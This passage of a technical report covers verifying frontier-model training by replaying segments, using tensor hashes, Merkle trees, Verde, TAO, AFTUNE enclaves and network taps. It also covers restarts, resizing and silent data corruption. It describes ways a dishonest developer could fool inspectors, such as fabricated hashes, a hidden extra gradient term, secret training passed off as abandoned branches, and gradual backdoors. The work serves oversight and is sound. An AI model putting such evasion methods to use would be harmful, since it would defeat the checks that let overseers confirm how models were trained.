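The returning gradients take up another 0.5 TB, so one boundary carries about 1 TB per step, around a fifth of a 4.8 TB checkpoint. The 15 boundaries between 16 stages carry about 16 TB, more than three times the size of a checkpoint. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, storing every boundary tensor would take more than 300 times as much space as the checkpoints, or about 15 exabytes over the run. The subtotals that tensor-parallel ranks exchange are even larger, about 2 petabytes per step.

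The developer can avoid storing all this by hashing each tensor as it crosses a boundary and then discarding it. With one 32-byte hash for each sequence, boundary and direction, a step produces about 60,000 hashes, or 2 MB. The whole run produces less than 2 TB. When the inspector asks about a step, the developer loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the run up to that step, and supplies the tensors. This takes up to 20 minutes on the original 8,192 chips.

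The developer can also arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes a tensor in small chunks, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The developer can then disclose one chunk along with a few other hashes that prove it belongs to the tensor. An inspector who samples a million weights therefore doesn't need the rest of the gradient.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing six tensors in every layer at every step and estimate that this would slow training by 0.5–1.5%. They also suggest keeping the weights from each of the last 100 steps, which would take 81 TB for a 405-billion-parameter model. The developer could then answer questions about recent steps without first rerunning earlier steps.

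Regenerated tensors must match the originals bit for bit, or their hashes will differ. In Cankaya's system, a developer that cannot produce data matching a recorded hash fails the check. If the data match but a replay gives a different output, the inspector investigates, because a technical fault could be the cause.

### How Verde narrows a dispute to one operator

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement between two companies that ran the same training program. If at least one company is honest, the referee accepts the right result. The procedure has four steps:

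1. Each company sends the referee hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first one on which they disagree.
2. The companies repeat only the stretch before that checkpoint, hashing 20 more closely spaced states. They continue like this until they have isolated one training step.
3. Each company lists the operators in that step, including those in the backward pass and the optimizer, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
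4. If the entries name different operators, the referee checks the declared model. If an input differs, the referee checks which version matches the starting checkpoint or the output of an earlier operator on which both companies agree. If only the output differs, the referee runs the operator.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each company repeats less than 6% of the run. With 100 checkpoints, it repeats about 1%, but the storage needed for an 8-billion-parameter model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

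Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee does about 100 times less work than running the model would take, but their experiments measured only the speed of the RepOps kernels and of hashing. For a frontier model, the reduction should be much larger. In the 400-billion-parameter example, multiplying one sequence by a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes one chip about a hundredth of a second, compared with 27 hours for the whole step.

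Verde needs two runs to compare, which is a more serious limitation for inspectors. A government usually has only the developer's run, so it would have to replay a segment itself before it could search for a difference. Verde would then help explain a mismatch, but it would not reduce the computation needed to find one. An inspector without a second run can still replay operators chosen at random.

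Verde also does not cover sums between GPUs. Arun and colleagues' version of RepOps gives matching bits only when each company uses a single GPU, and they leave distributed training for future work. But Verde's search should extend to these sums, since the referee could treat an all-reduce as one more operator, with every rank's tensor as an input, and recompute the sum only for a disputed chunk.

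The inspector can also replay only part of a single operator. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recomputing randomly chosen entries of a matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will almost certainly include one of them, but it would probably miss a change to only a few entries. The inspector also still has to add each entry's products in the kernel's original order.

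*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) narrows disputes in a similar way but accepts small rounding differences. It compares each operator's output with two limits, a mathematical worst case and a much tighter one based on tests on several types of GPU. In attempts to change Qwen3-8B's answers without exceeding the limits, up to 2.4% succeeded against the worst-case limit and none against the tighter one. These tests used 32-bit inference, so they don't show that the same limits would work for 16-bit training.

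### Replaying blocks of a model inside an enclave

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers check a cloud company's fine-tuning and inference by replaying pieces of the work. The replay runs in an *enclave*, a protected part of a processor that the company cannot tamper with, and the customer learns only whether the check passed, not the model's weights. Enclaves have little memory (16 GB in these tests), so AFTUNE divides training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps.

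A typical block covers four layers and eight steps. The company records the activations and gradients at the block's first and last layers for every step, and hashes the weights and optimizer variables at its first and last steps. The enclave loads the starting state, runs the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer, and compares the results with the record.

Neighbouring blocks share their boundary tensors, so one hash serves as both the output of one block and the input of the next. Each block gets its activations from the block before it, its gradients from the block after it, and its weights from the previous block for the same layers. These links lead back to the original model, whose hash the company published beforehand, and to the customer's own data.

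With blocks of this size, fine-tuning took 21% longer for Llama-3.1-8B and 19% longer for Qwen2.5-14B, mostly because of hashing. The slowdown was much larger than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated, but each fine-tuning step used only 16 samples. A pre-training step does far more arithmetic for each weight, so hashing the weights should take a smaller share of the time. Checking one block in the enclave took 48 seconds for Llama and 58 for Qwen.

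Training needs a much larger record than inference, which has no backward pass or optimizer. For the Llama model, AFTUNE stored about 70 MB per training sample, compared with at most 4 MB per inference request.

AFTUNE accepts small numerical differences, and Jin and colleagues tested whether a dishonest company could exploit them. For inference in BF16, rounding errors were often as large as the changes needed to alter the model's answer, so they recommend 32-bit numbers. For training, planting a backdoor required weight changes far larger than the rounding errors. But they did not test a backdoor that the company adds gradually over many blocks, which would be harder to detect.

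AFTUNE also does not cover gradient sums between GPUs. An inspector could include these sums in a block by replaying one pipeline stage for the whole batch. In the 400-billion-parameter example, this would take eight chips about 12 minutes and require 2 TB of boundary tensors. The chips would still have to add the 64 copies' gradients in the original order, using virtual ranks. A 16 GB enclave would be too small, since a single layer's weights and optimizer variables need 38 GB.

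### Using network taps as an independent record

The developer's own software is the simplest source of boundary hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that its chips never ran. They therefore want the hashes to come from an independent source, such as a network tap that hashes the traffic between servers. If the software fixes the order of communication, the developer can later reproduce the traffic by repeating the step.

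Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the optical links between AI chips would cost about 0.2–1.5% as much as the data centre. In the cheapest version, a glass splitter on every fibre between groups of 256 chips diverts a little of the light. An optical switch then connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a processor that hashes the data. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic and cost $25,000 for a group of chips worth $12 million. The developer could not predict which tensors the tap would sample.

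Taps cannot capture traffic at every boundary. Tensor-parallel traffic usually stays inside a server or rack and travels over copper, which nobody can split passively. Tapping it would require help from the makers of the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects that to take at least a year. A rack of 576 chips could pre-train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026 without sending any gradients outside the rack. For copper links, an inspector has to rely on the developer's log.

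The inspector also has to work out which tensor a sample came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open engineering problem, while Cankaya proposes labelling each transfer with its layer, step and type of tensor. In a ring all-reduce, a tap captures running subtotals, so the inspector also needs to know which ranks' gradients each subtotal includes.

Taps that store only hashes are useless if the developer cannot regenerate the exact bits. Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled tensors themselves, since they sample so little traffic. This would let the inspector accept an approximate match.

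### Why every boundary has to match

Every part of a step can pass its own replay even if the step as a whole is wrong. For example, if the developer's log lists one tensor as the output of the first pipeline stage and a different one as the input of the second, both stages can still pass.

The gradient sum offers an even easier way to cheat. A developer could train on secret examples and add their gradient as a 65th term. All 64 copies would pass, and only a check of the sum would reveal the extra term. An inspector therefore has to confirm that:

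- the first stages received exactly the declared batch, with every sequence appearing once;
- each stage's input was the previous stage's output, and the gradients match in the other direction;
- the gradient sum contained every copy's gradient and nothing else;
- the optimizer used that sum, and every copy started the next step with the resulting weights.

If all these boundaries match and every piece is correct, the whole step is correct. The first piece starts from the declared data and weights, and each later piece starts from results the inspector has already confirmed.

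Starting each piece from its recorded inputs also helps the inspector find the source of an error. *SENTINEL* (2026), which covers training among participants who do not trust one another, describes how one bad activation contaminates every later stage, so a checker may blame honest participants. If the inspector gives each stage the input it actually received, a stage that computed correctly still passes, and only the one that introduced the error fails.

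Comparing 2 MB of hashes per step takes almost no computation, so an inspector can check the pipeline boundaries in every step and replay only a sample of pieces. But sampling pieces does not reduce the computation needed to catch a small fraud. The 64 copies and 16 stages make 1,024 pieces per step. If the developer falsifies one piece in every step, the inspector must replay about 3,000 random pieces to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, which takes eight chips about 10 hours. Replaying one whole step on the same chips takes 3 hours 20 minutes and is certain to include a false piece. An inspector who can imitate the whole layout should replay whole steps, and replay individual pieces when that is impractical or when a mismatch needs explaining.

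## What do failures, restarts and resizing do to the record?

The segments discussed so far each kept one layout throughout, but during a long training run chips fail, engineers change the code, and the cluster shrinks and grows. Any of these events can change the order in which numbers are added, the data in a step, or the software. An inspector who does not know about these changes may find mismatches in an honest record.

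### How often large runs stop

According to Meta's often-cited 2024 figures, Llama 3's training on 16,384 chips was interrupted every 2.78 hours on average over 54 days, or about 470 times in all. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures and restarts runs on the company's clusters. It dealt with 175 incidents in a three-month run on 9,600 chips and 125 in a one-month run on the same number of chips. Engineers' own changes to the code or data accounted for 20 incidents in the three-month run and 31 in the one-month run.

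Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, which is about nine a day with eight chips per server. For 100,000 chips, it gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions hardware interruptions several times an hour in a run across several data centres.

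At Llama 3's rate, the 64-day run in the earlier example would have about 550 interruptions, or one for every 17 segments of 100 steps. An inspector who picks 60 segments at random should expect three or four of them to contain an interruption.

### Abandoned steps

After a failure, operators traditionally stop every chip, replace the broken machine and load the last checkpoint. If a run saves a checkpoint at step 12,300 and fails just after step 12,360, the cluster computes steps 12,301 to 12,360 again. Both attempts leave hashes and logs, but the final model comes only from the second. Unless training is deterministic and the layout stays the same, the results of the two attempts increasingly differ, and an inspector who compares a replay with the abandoned first attempt will see a mismatch.

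With this kind of restart, all the steps that counted between two checkpoints come from a single unbroken attempt, so the segment still has only one layout.

After a manual restart, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back and repeat several steps to confirm that the new code gives the same loss curve bit for bit. Hashes of the repeated steps could serve as evidence for an inspector, as they did after OPEN-1B's restarts.

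Abandoned steps still use computation, so they have to count towards the total under an agreement that limits computation. Google says that about 4.5% of the steps it computed were replays or rollbacks for debugging. A dishonest developer could also describe secret training as an abandoned branch. The record therefore has to include abandoned branches, and the inspector should be able to select them for replay too.

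### Replaced machines and new code

ByteRobust replaces failed machines with spares it keeps ready, without changing the rest of the cluster. If a spare has the same type of chip and takes over the failed machine's rank numbers, the declared layout stays the same. The communication library may still arrange its rings differently, because the new machine has different physical connections. Some software also renumbers the ranks. NVIDIA's *Resiliency*, a guide to fault-tolerant training, describes an experimental restart feature that can exclude unhealthy ranks and bring in reserve workers.

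A restart can also bring in new kernels. Wan and colleagues explain that ByteRobust holds non-urgent code updates until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and installs them during the restart. In the two ByteDance runs, successive code updates raised training efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level. An inspector who used the final version to replay an early segment would probably get different bits. ByteRobust saves every code change in a database, so at least one large developer already keeps this part of the record.

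### Continuing with fewer copies

Salpekar and colleagues found that at 100,000 chips, returning to a checkpoint took up to 10 minutes, which left only eight minutes of training between failures. Their alternative lets one data-parallel copy of the model fail without stopping the others. In a test on 98,000 chips, they ran 12 copies of about 8,192 chips each, and when one failed, the other 11 kept training. They estimate that this raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%.

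A replay of such a run has to account for several changes:

- **The batch shrinks.** The 11 remaining copies do not take over the missing data, so the gradient is an average over fewer sequences. Salpekar and colleagues also recommend multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy copies, here $\sqrt{11/12}$, or about 0.96.
- **The data arrive in a different order.** When the failed copy returns, it resumes its own data where it stopped, so those sequences enter training later than planned. The software saves the data position of every chip after each step, which is exactly what an inspector needs.
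- **The returning copy adds zeros.** It loads the current state from a healthy copy while the others train, and contributes a gradient of zero to that step. Adding zero is exact, but the extra participant changes how the ring cuts up the array, and therefore the order of the other additions.
- **A failed copy may still have contributed.** If it fails during the all-reduce, one surviving copy may already have the complete sum while others do not. The first moves on to the next step, and the others discard their attempt and later load its state. The step that counts then includes the failed copy's gradient.

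In smaller tests on 256 chips, frequent failures of this kind did not noticeably affect the models' final quality. Developers therefore have little reason of their own to avoid these changes, so inspectors should expect them.

Google's system also continues with fewer groups of chips after a local failure. It loses tens of seconds per interruption and runs at about 97% of normal speed until the missing group returns. Salpekar and colleagues point out that Google has not published further details, so an inspector would have to ask whether the remaining chips take over the missing part of the batch.

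### Rerouted and skipped data

Other recovery schemes keep the whole batch but reassign parts of it. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that gives a failed node's micro-batches to other nodes in the same pipeline stage and can move some of its layers to other stages. Each micro-batch and layer keeps its original random-number state, so dropout affects the same activations. The system also adjusts the gradient average because some nodes now process more micro-batches than others. The step is mathematically the same, but adding the numbers in a different order can still change the result slightly. For an exact replay, the inspector needs a record of which node processed each micro-batch and in what order.

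When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers may also skip problematic batches or change settings such as the learning rate, according to Wan and colleagues. OPEN-1B's software skipped steps by a fixed rule, which an inspector can apply again during the replay. Engineers' decisions don't follow a fixed rule, so the developer has to record which batches it skipped, which settings it changed, and at which step.

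Manual skipping also gives a dishonest developer some freedom to choose its data after seeing how training is going. A developer can reduce suspicion of this by committing to a hash of each decision before training resumes.

### Silent data corruption

The events described so far make a replay harder, but a good enough record can make up for them. *Silent data corruption* is harder to deal with. A faulty chip produces a wrong number without an error message, and the run continues. A healthy chip will not reproduce that number, so the inspector's replay will not match the original run even though the developer reported everything honestly.

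In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues compared 15 nodes that had failed a cloud company's tests with healthy ones. With deterministic software, all the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference had to come from a hardware fault. The faulty nodes varied widely. In the test of attention's forward pass, almost 3% of the numbers were wrong on the worst node, while three nodes showed no errors. Even the faulty nodes computed correctly most of the time, with occasional bursts of errors.

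The errors usually had little effect on a single step. In the worst case, they changed the gradient by 5% of its size. The loss also stayed close to normal during pre-training, but the weights gradually moved away from those on the healthy nodes.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two models with 124 and 135 million parameters. Errors in the attention queries and keys caused only a modest immediate change in the loss but the largest change by the end of training. Errors in some other parts caused bigger jumps that faded. A developer who watches only the loss may therefore miss the most lasting corruption.

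Google looks for corruption by replaying its own steps. If a step has suspicious statistics, the cluster repeats it immediately and compares checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. During the *Gemini 2.5* run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or about 140 steps in the 400-billion-parameter example. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a similar method, which recomputes the latest step when it detects a potentially harmful weight update. The paper notes that corruption can also resemble harmless numerical noise, and the method may miss those cases.

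Corruption that escapes these checks affects the replay of only the segments where it happens. The next segment starts from the recorded weights, including any wrong values, so a healthy inspector cluster can replay it exactly. An honest run with occasional corruption should therefore produce isolated mismatches.

### How EasyScale lets a run change size

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *EasyScale*, tackled resizing before most of this work. They wanted training jobs to use whatever chips were idle in a shared cluster, but found that existing systems gave different models on different numbers of chips. EasyScale prevents this by separating logical workers from physical chips:

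1. The user chooses a fixed number of logical workers, say four. The batch size and learning rate depend on this number and never on the number of chips.
2. If only two chips are available, each runs two logical workers in turn, like virtual ranks, and moves each worker's gradient to host memory.
3. Workers on the same chip share one copy of the weights and optimizer variables, which are identical for all of them. The software saves only what differs, such as each worker's random-number state.
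4. After the last worker finishes, the software adds the gradients. Each logical worker has a permanent rank number for this sum, whichever chip it runs on.
5. When the number of chips changes, EasyScale saves a checkpoint with one copy of the weights and optimizer variables, the states of all the workers, and the contents of the gradient buckets.

PyTorch normally rearranges its gradient buckets after the first step, according to the order in which gradients become ready. A restart loses that arrangement, so the first step afterwards can add gradients in a different order. Keeping the order the same requires the old buckets, so EasyScale restores them and prevents PyTorch from rearranging them.

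The data loader prepares batches before the chips use them, so its random-number generators are ahead of the training step. EasyScale keeps the generators' earlier states in a queue and saves those for batches not yet used.

Li and colleagues trained models for 100 steps on four Nvidia V100 chips, then 100 on two V100s, then 100 on one V100 and two older P100s. With the saved buckets, the losses on two V100s were identical to those of an ordinary four-chip run. Without them, the losses diverged at the first change of chips. Getting identical losses on the mixed set also required kernels that work the same way on both types of chip.

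EasyScale's overhead was negligible on chips of the same type, and switching between workers added at most 1%. Supporting different types of chip added less than 1% for four of the eight models. The overhead averaged 236% for the other four, which relied on fast Nvidia convolution kernels that EasyScale had to turn off.

In EasyScale, moving a run to an inspector's smaller cluster is like resizing it once more. But EasyScale covers only data parallelism, and the published comparison shows losses rather than complete training states.

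Developers of later systems for larger models have mostly accepted similar results instead of identical ones. *DynaTrain* (2026) can change data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism during a run, and its developers checked it by comparing loss curves. *Zephon* (2026), a paper on the data loader mentioned earlier, reports loss curves on 8, 16, 32 and 64 chips that were close but not identical. Exact results across a resize require both a data stream like the one Donaghy and colleagues built for OPEN-1B and sums that do not depend on the layout, as in the run whose layout Rhyner and colleagues changed every 40 steps.

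### A run that shrinks from 128 copies to 120

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model trains on 16,384 chips as 128 copies of 128 chips each, numbered from 0. Each step uses 1,920 sequences of 8,192 tokens, one per micro-batch. The developer saves checkpoints at steps 50,000 and 50,100. During step 50,041, a network fault removes eight copies, and the remaining 120 retry the step and continue with the same total batch.

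If the software deals out sequences as OPEN-1B's does and combines the copies' gradients in a ring, the change affects the arithmetic as follows:

| | Steps 50,001–50,040 | Steps 50,041–50,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-batches per copy | 15 | 16 |
| Place of sequence 500 | Copy 116, fourth micro-batch | Copy 20, fifth micro-batch |
| Factors in the average | 1/15, then 1/128 | 1/16, then 1/120 |
| Where the ring starts adding, for a gradient just past the middle of the array | Copy 64 | Copy 60 |

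The average is mathematically the same in both columns, but the rounding differs because 15 and 120 are not powers of two.

An inspector with 128 chips can run one copy at a time in its original layout:

1. Load the checkpoint from step 50,000 and replay 40 steps with 128 virtual copies.
2. Ignore the failed attempt at step 50,041, and start that step with the random-number states and data position that the retry used.
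3. Regroup the sequences for 120 copies, and switch to the new ring order, buckets and averaging factors. If the copies also divided the optimizer variables among themselves, regroup the subtotals of the gradient norm.
4. Replay the remaining 60 steps and compare the result with the checkpoint from step 50,100.

The change adds no computation, so the replay still takes about 21 hours. If the developer had not recorded when the change happened, and the inspector had only the two checkpoints to compare, the inspector might have to try every step at which the change could have happened. That could mean replaying about 5,000 steps over 43 days. With a hash for every step, the inspector could instead continue with 128 copies until the first mismatch and then switch to 120.

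The developer could also have kept 15 sequences per copy and let the batch shrink to 1,800. The inspector would then need to know which 120 sequences were missing from each step, when they returned, and whether the learning rate changed.

A batch of 2,048 sequences divides evenly among 128 copies, with 16 sequences each. With 120 copies, 112 would have to process 17 sequences and the other eight would process 18. Donaghy and colleagues recommend choosing a batch size that gives every copy the same number of micro-batches.

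A simpler solution is to save an extra checkpoint whenever the layout changes, so that no segment contains two layouts. The surviving copies hold the complete training state, so they can save it before continuing. At 4.8 TB each, 550 extra checkpoints would take 2.6 petabytes, about 6% more than the 45 petabytes of regular ones.

### The minimum record

The example shows what the developer has to write down for each interval between changes:

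| What to record | What can change it |
|---|---|
| First and last step, full layout, and the chip that held each rank | Failures, replacements, resizing |
| Copies that contributed to each step, averaging factors, learning rate | Copies leaving or rejoining |
| Collective algorithm, library version, order of ranks, chunk boundaries | Restarts, new connections, resizing |
| Versions of the code and kernels, including any choices made by autotuning | Updates installed during restarts |
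| Contents and order of the gradient buckets | Restarts, resizing |
| Random-number states, data position of each rank, assignment of micro-batches | Recovery, rerouting |
| Discarded branches, with their first and last steps and hashes | Returns to a checkpoint, retried steps |
| Manual interventions, such as skipped batches or new settings | Engineers' decisions |

Most of this takes little space. At 20 bytes per chip, a rank map for 16,384 chips is about 330 kilobytes, so 550 maps would take less than 200 MB. Keeping the record complete is harder, and a single omission can make an honest developer's segment fail, so software should write the record automatically. The developer should hash each entry when the event happens, so that the developer cannot later invent an interruption to explain a mismatch.

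### Telling a fault from a fraud

Even with a complete record, some replays will fail. Cankaya notes that the inspector can't tell the cause from the mismatch alone. It could be an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the inspector's software. The threat of detection is a much weaker deterrent if a developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but an inspector who treats every malfunction as a violation will soon cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate.

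An experimental procedure in NVIDIA's software could serve as a starting point. When a training step gives an unexpected result, the software repeats the step on the same chip. A different result suggests a temporary error. If the result is the same, the software repeats the step on another chip. A different result there suggests a persistent fault in the first chip, while the same result suggests the original was correct.

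An inspector could adapt this by first repeating the replay on the inspector cluster. If two replays disagree, the problem is probably in the inspector's own hardware or software. If replays on several chips agree with one another but not with the record, the record is false or incomplete, or the original hardware made an error. The inspector can then look for a missing layout detail and use hashes of boundary tensors to find the first operation that differs.

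Testing the original chip can confirm a fault but cannot rule one out. ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one case of corruption, and Wan and colleagues report that an Nvidia diagnostic tool catches only 70% of faulty machines. ByteRobust can also look for faulty machines by replaying a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines, it might first form six groups of four, one of them containing machines 12 to 15, then regroup them so that machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 are together. If both of these groups fail, machine 13 is the likely cause because it is the only machine in both.

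Hardware logs provide some independent evidence. Google Cloud, for example, logs every automatic recovery action on its training clusters and has a separate category for customers' reports of silent data corruption. A log entry is more convincing if the developer hashed it before the inspector chose the segment. Silent corruption often leaves no log entry, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that no corruption occurred.

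The pattern of mismatches may be a better way to tell hardware errors from secret training data. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to only seven machines, so repeated mismatches that lead back to a few machines are consistent with hardware errors. In one case, the visible damage was confined to 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion. Secret training data would normally change the gradient of nearly every weight, though an early hardware error can also spread that far.

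Allowing a fixed number of unexplained mismatches would protect honest developers but make falsification harder to catch. Suppose nobody had noticed the 140 corrupted steps in the earlier estimate, and each was in a different segment. About 1.5% of segments would then fail, and an inspector who replayed 60 segments would have a 60% chance of finding at least one failure. If the inspector allowed three unexplained failures, an honest developer would pass about 99% of the time, but the chance of catching a developer that falsified 5% of its segments would fall from 95% to roughly 35%.

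It would be better to investigate every mismatch and replay more segments when the cause remains unclear. Developers can help by catching corruption during the run, as Google does. Repeating the corrupted step leaves a discarded attempt in the record, which is easier to explain than a failed replay months later.
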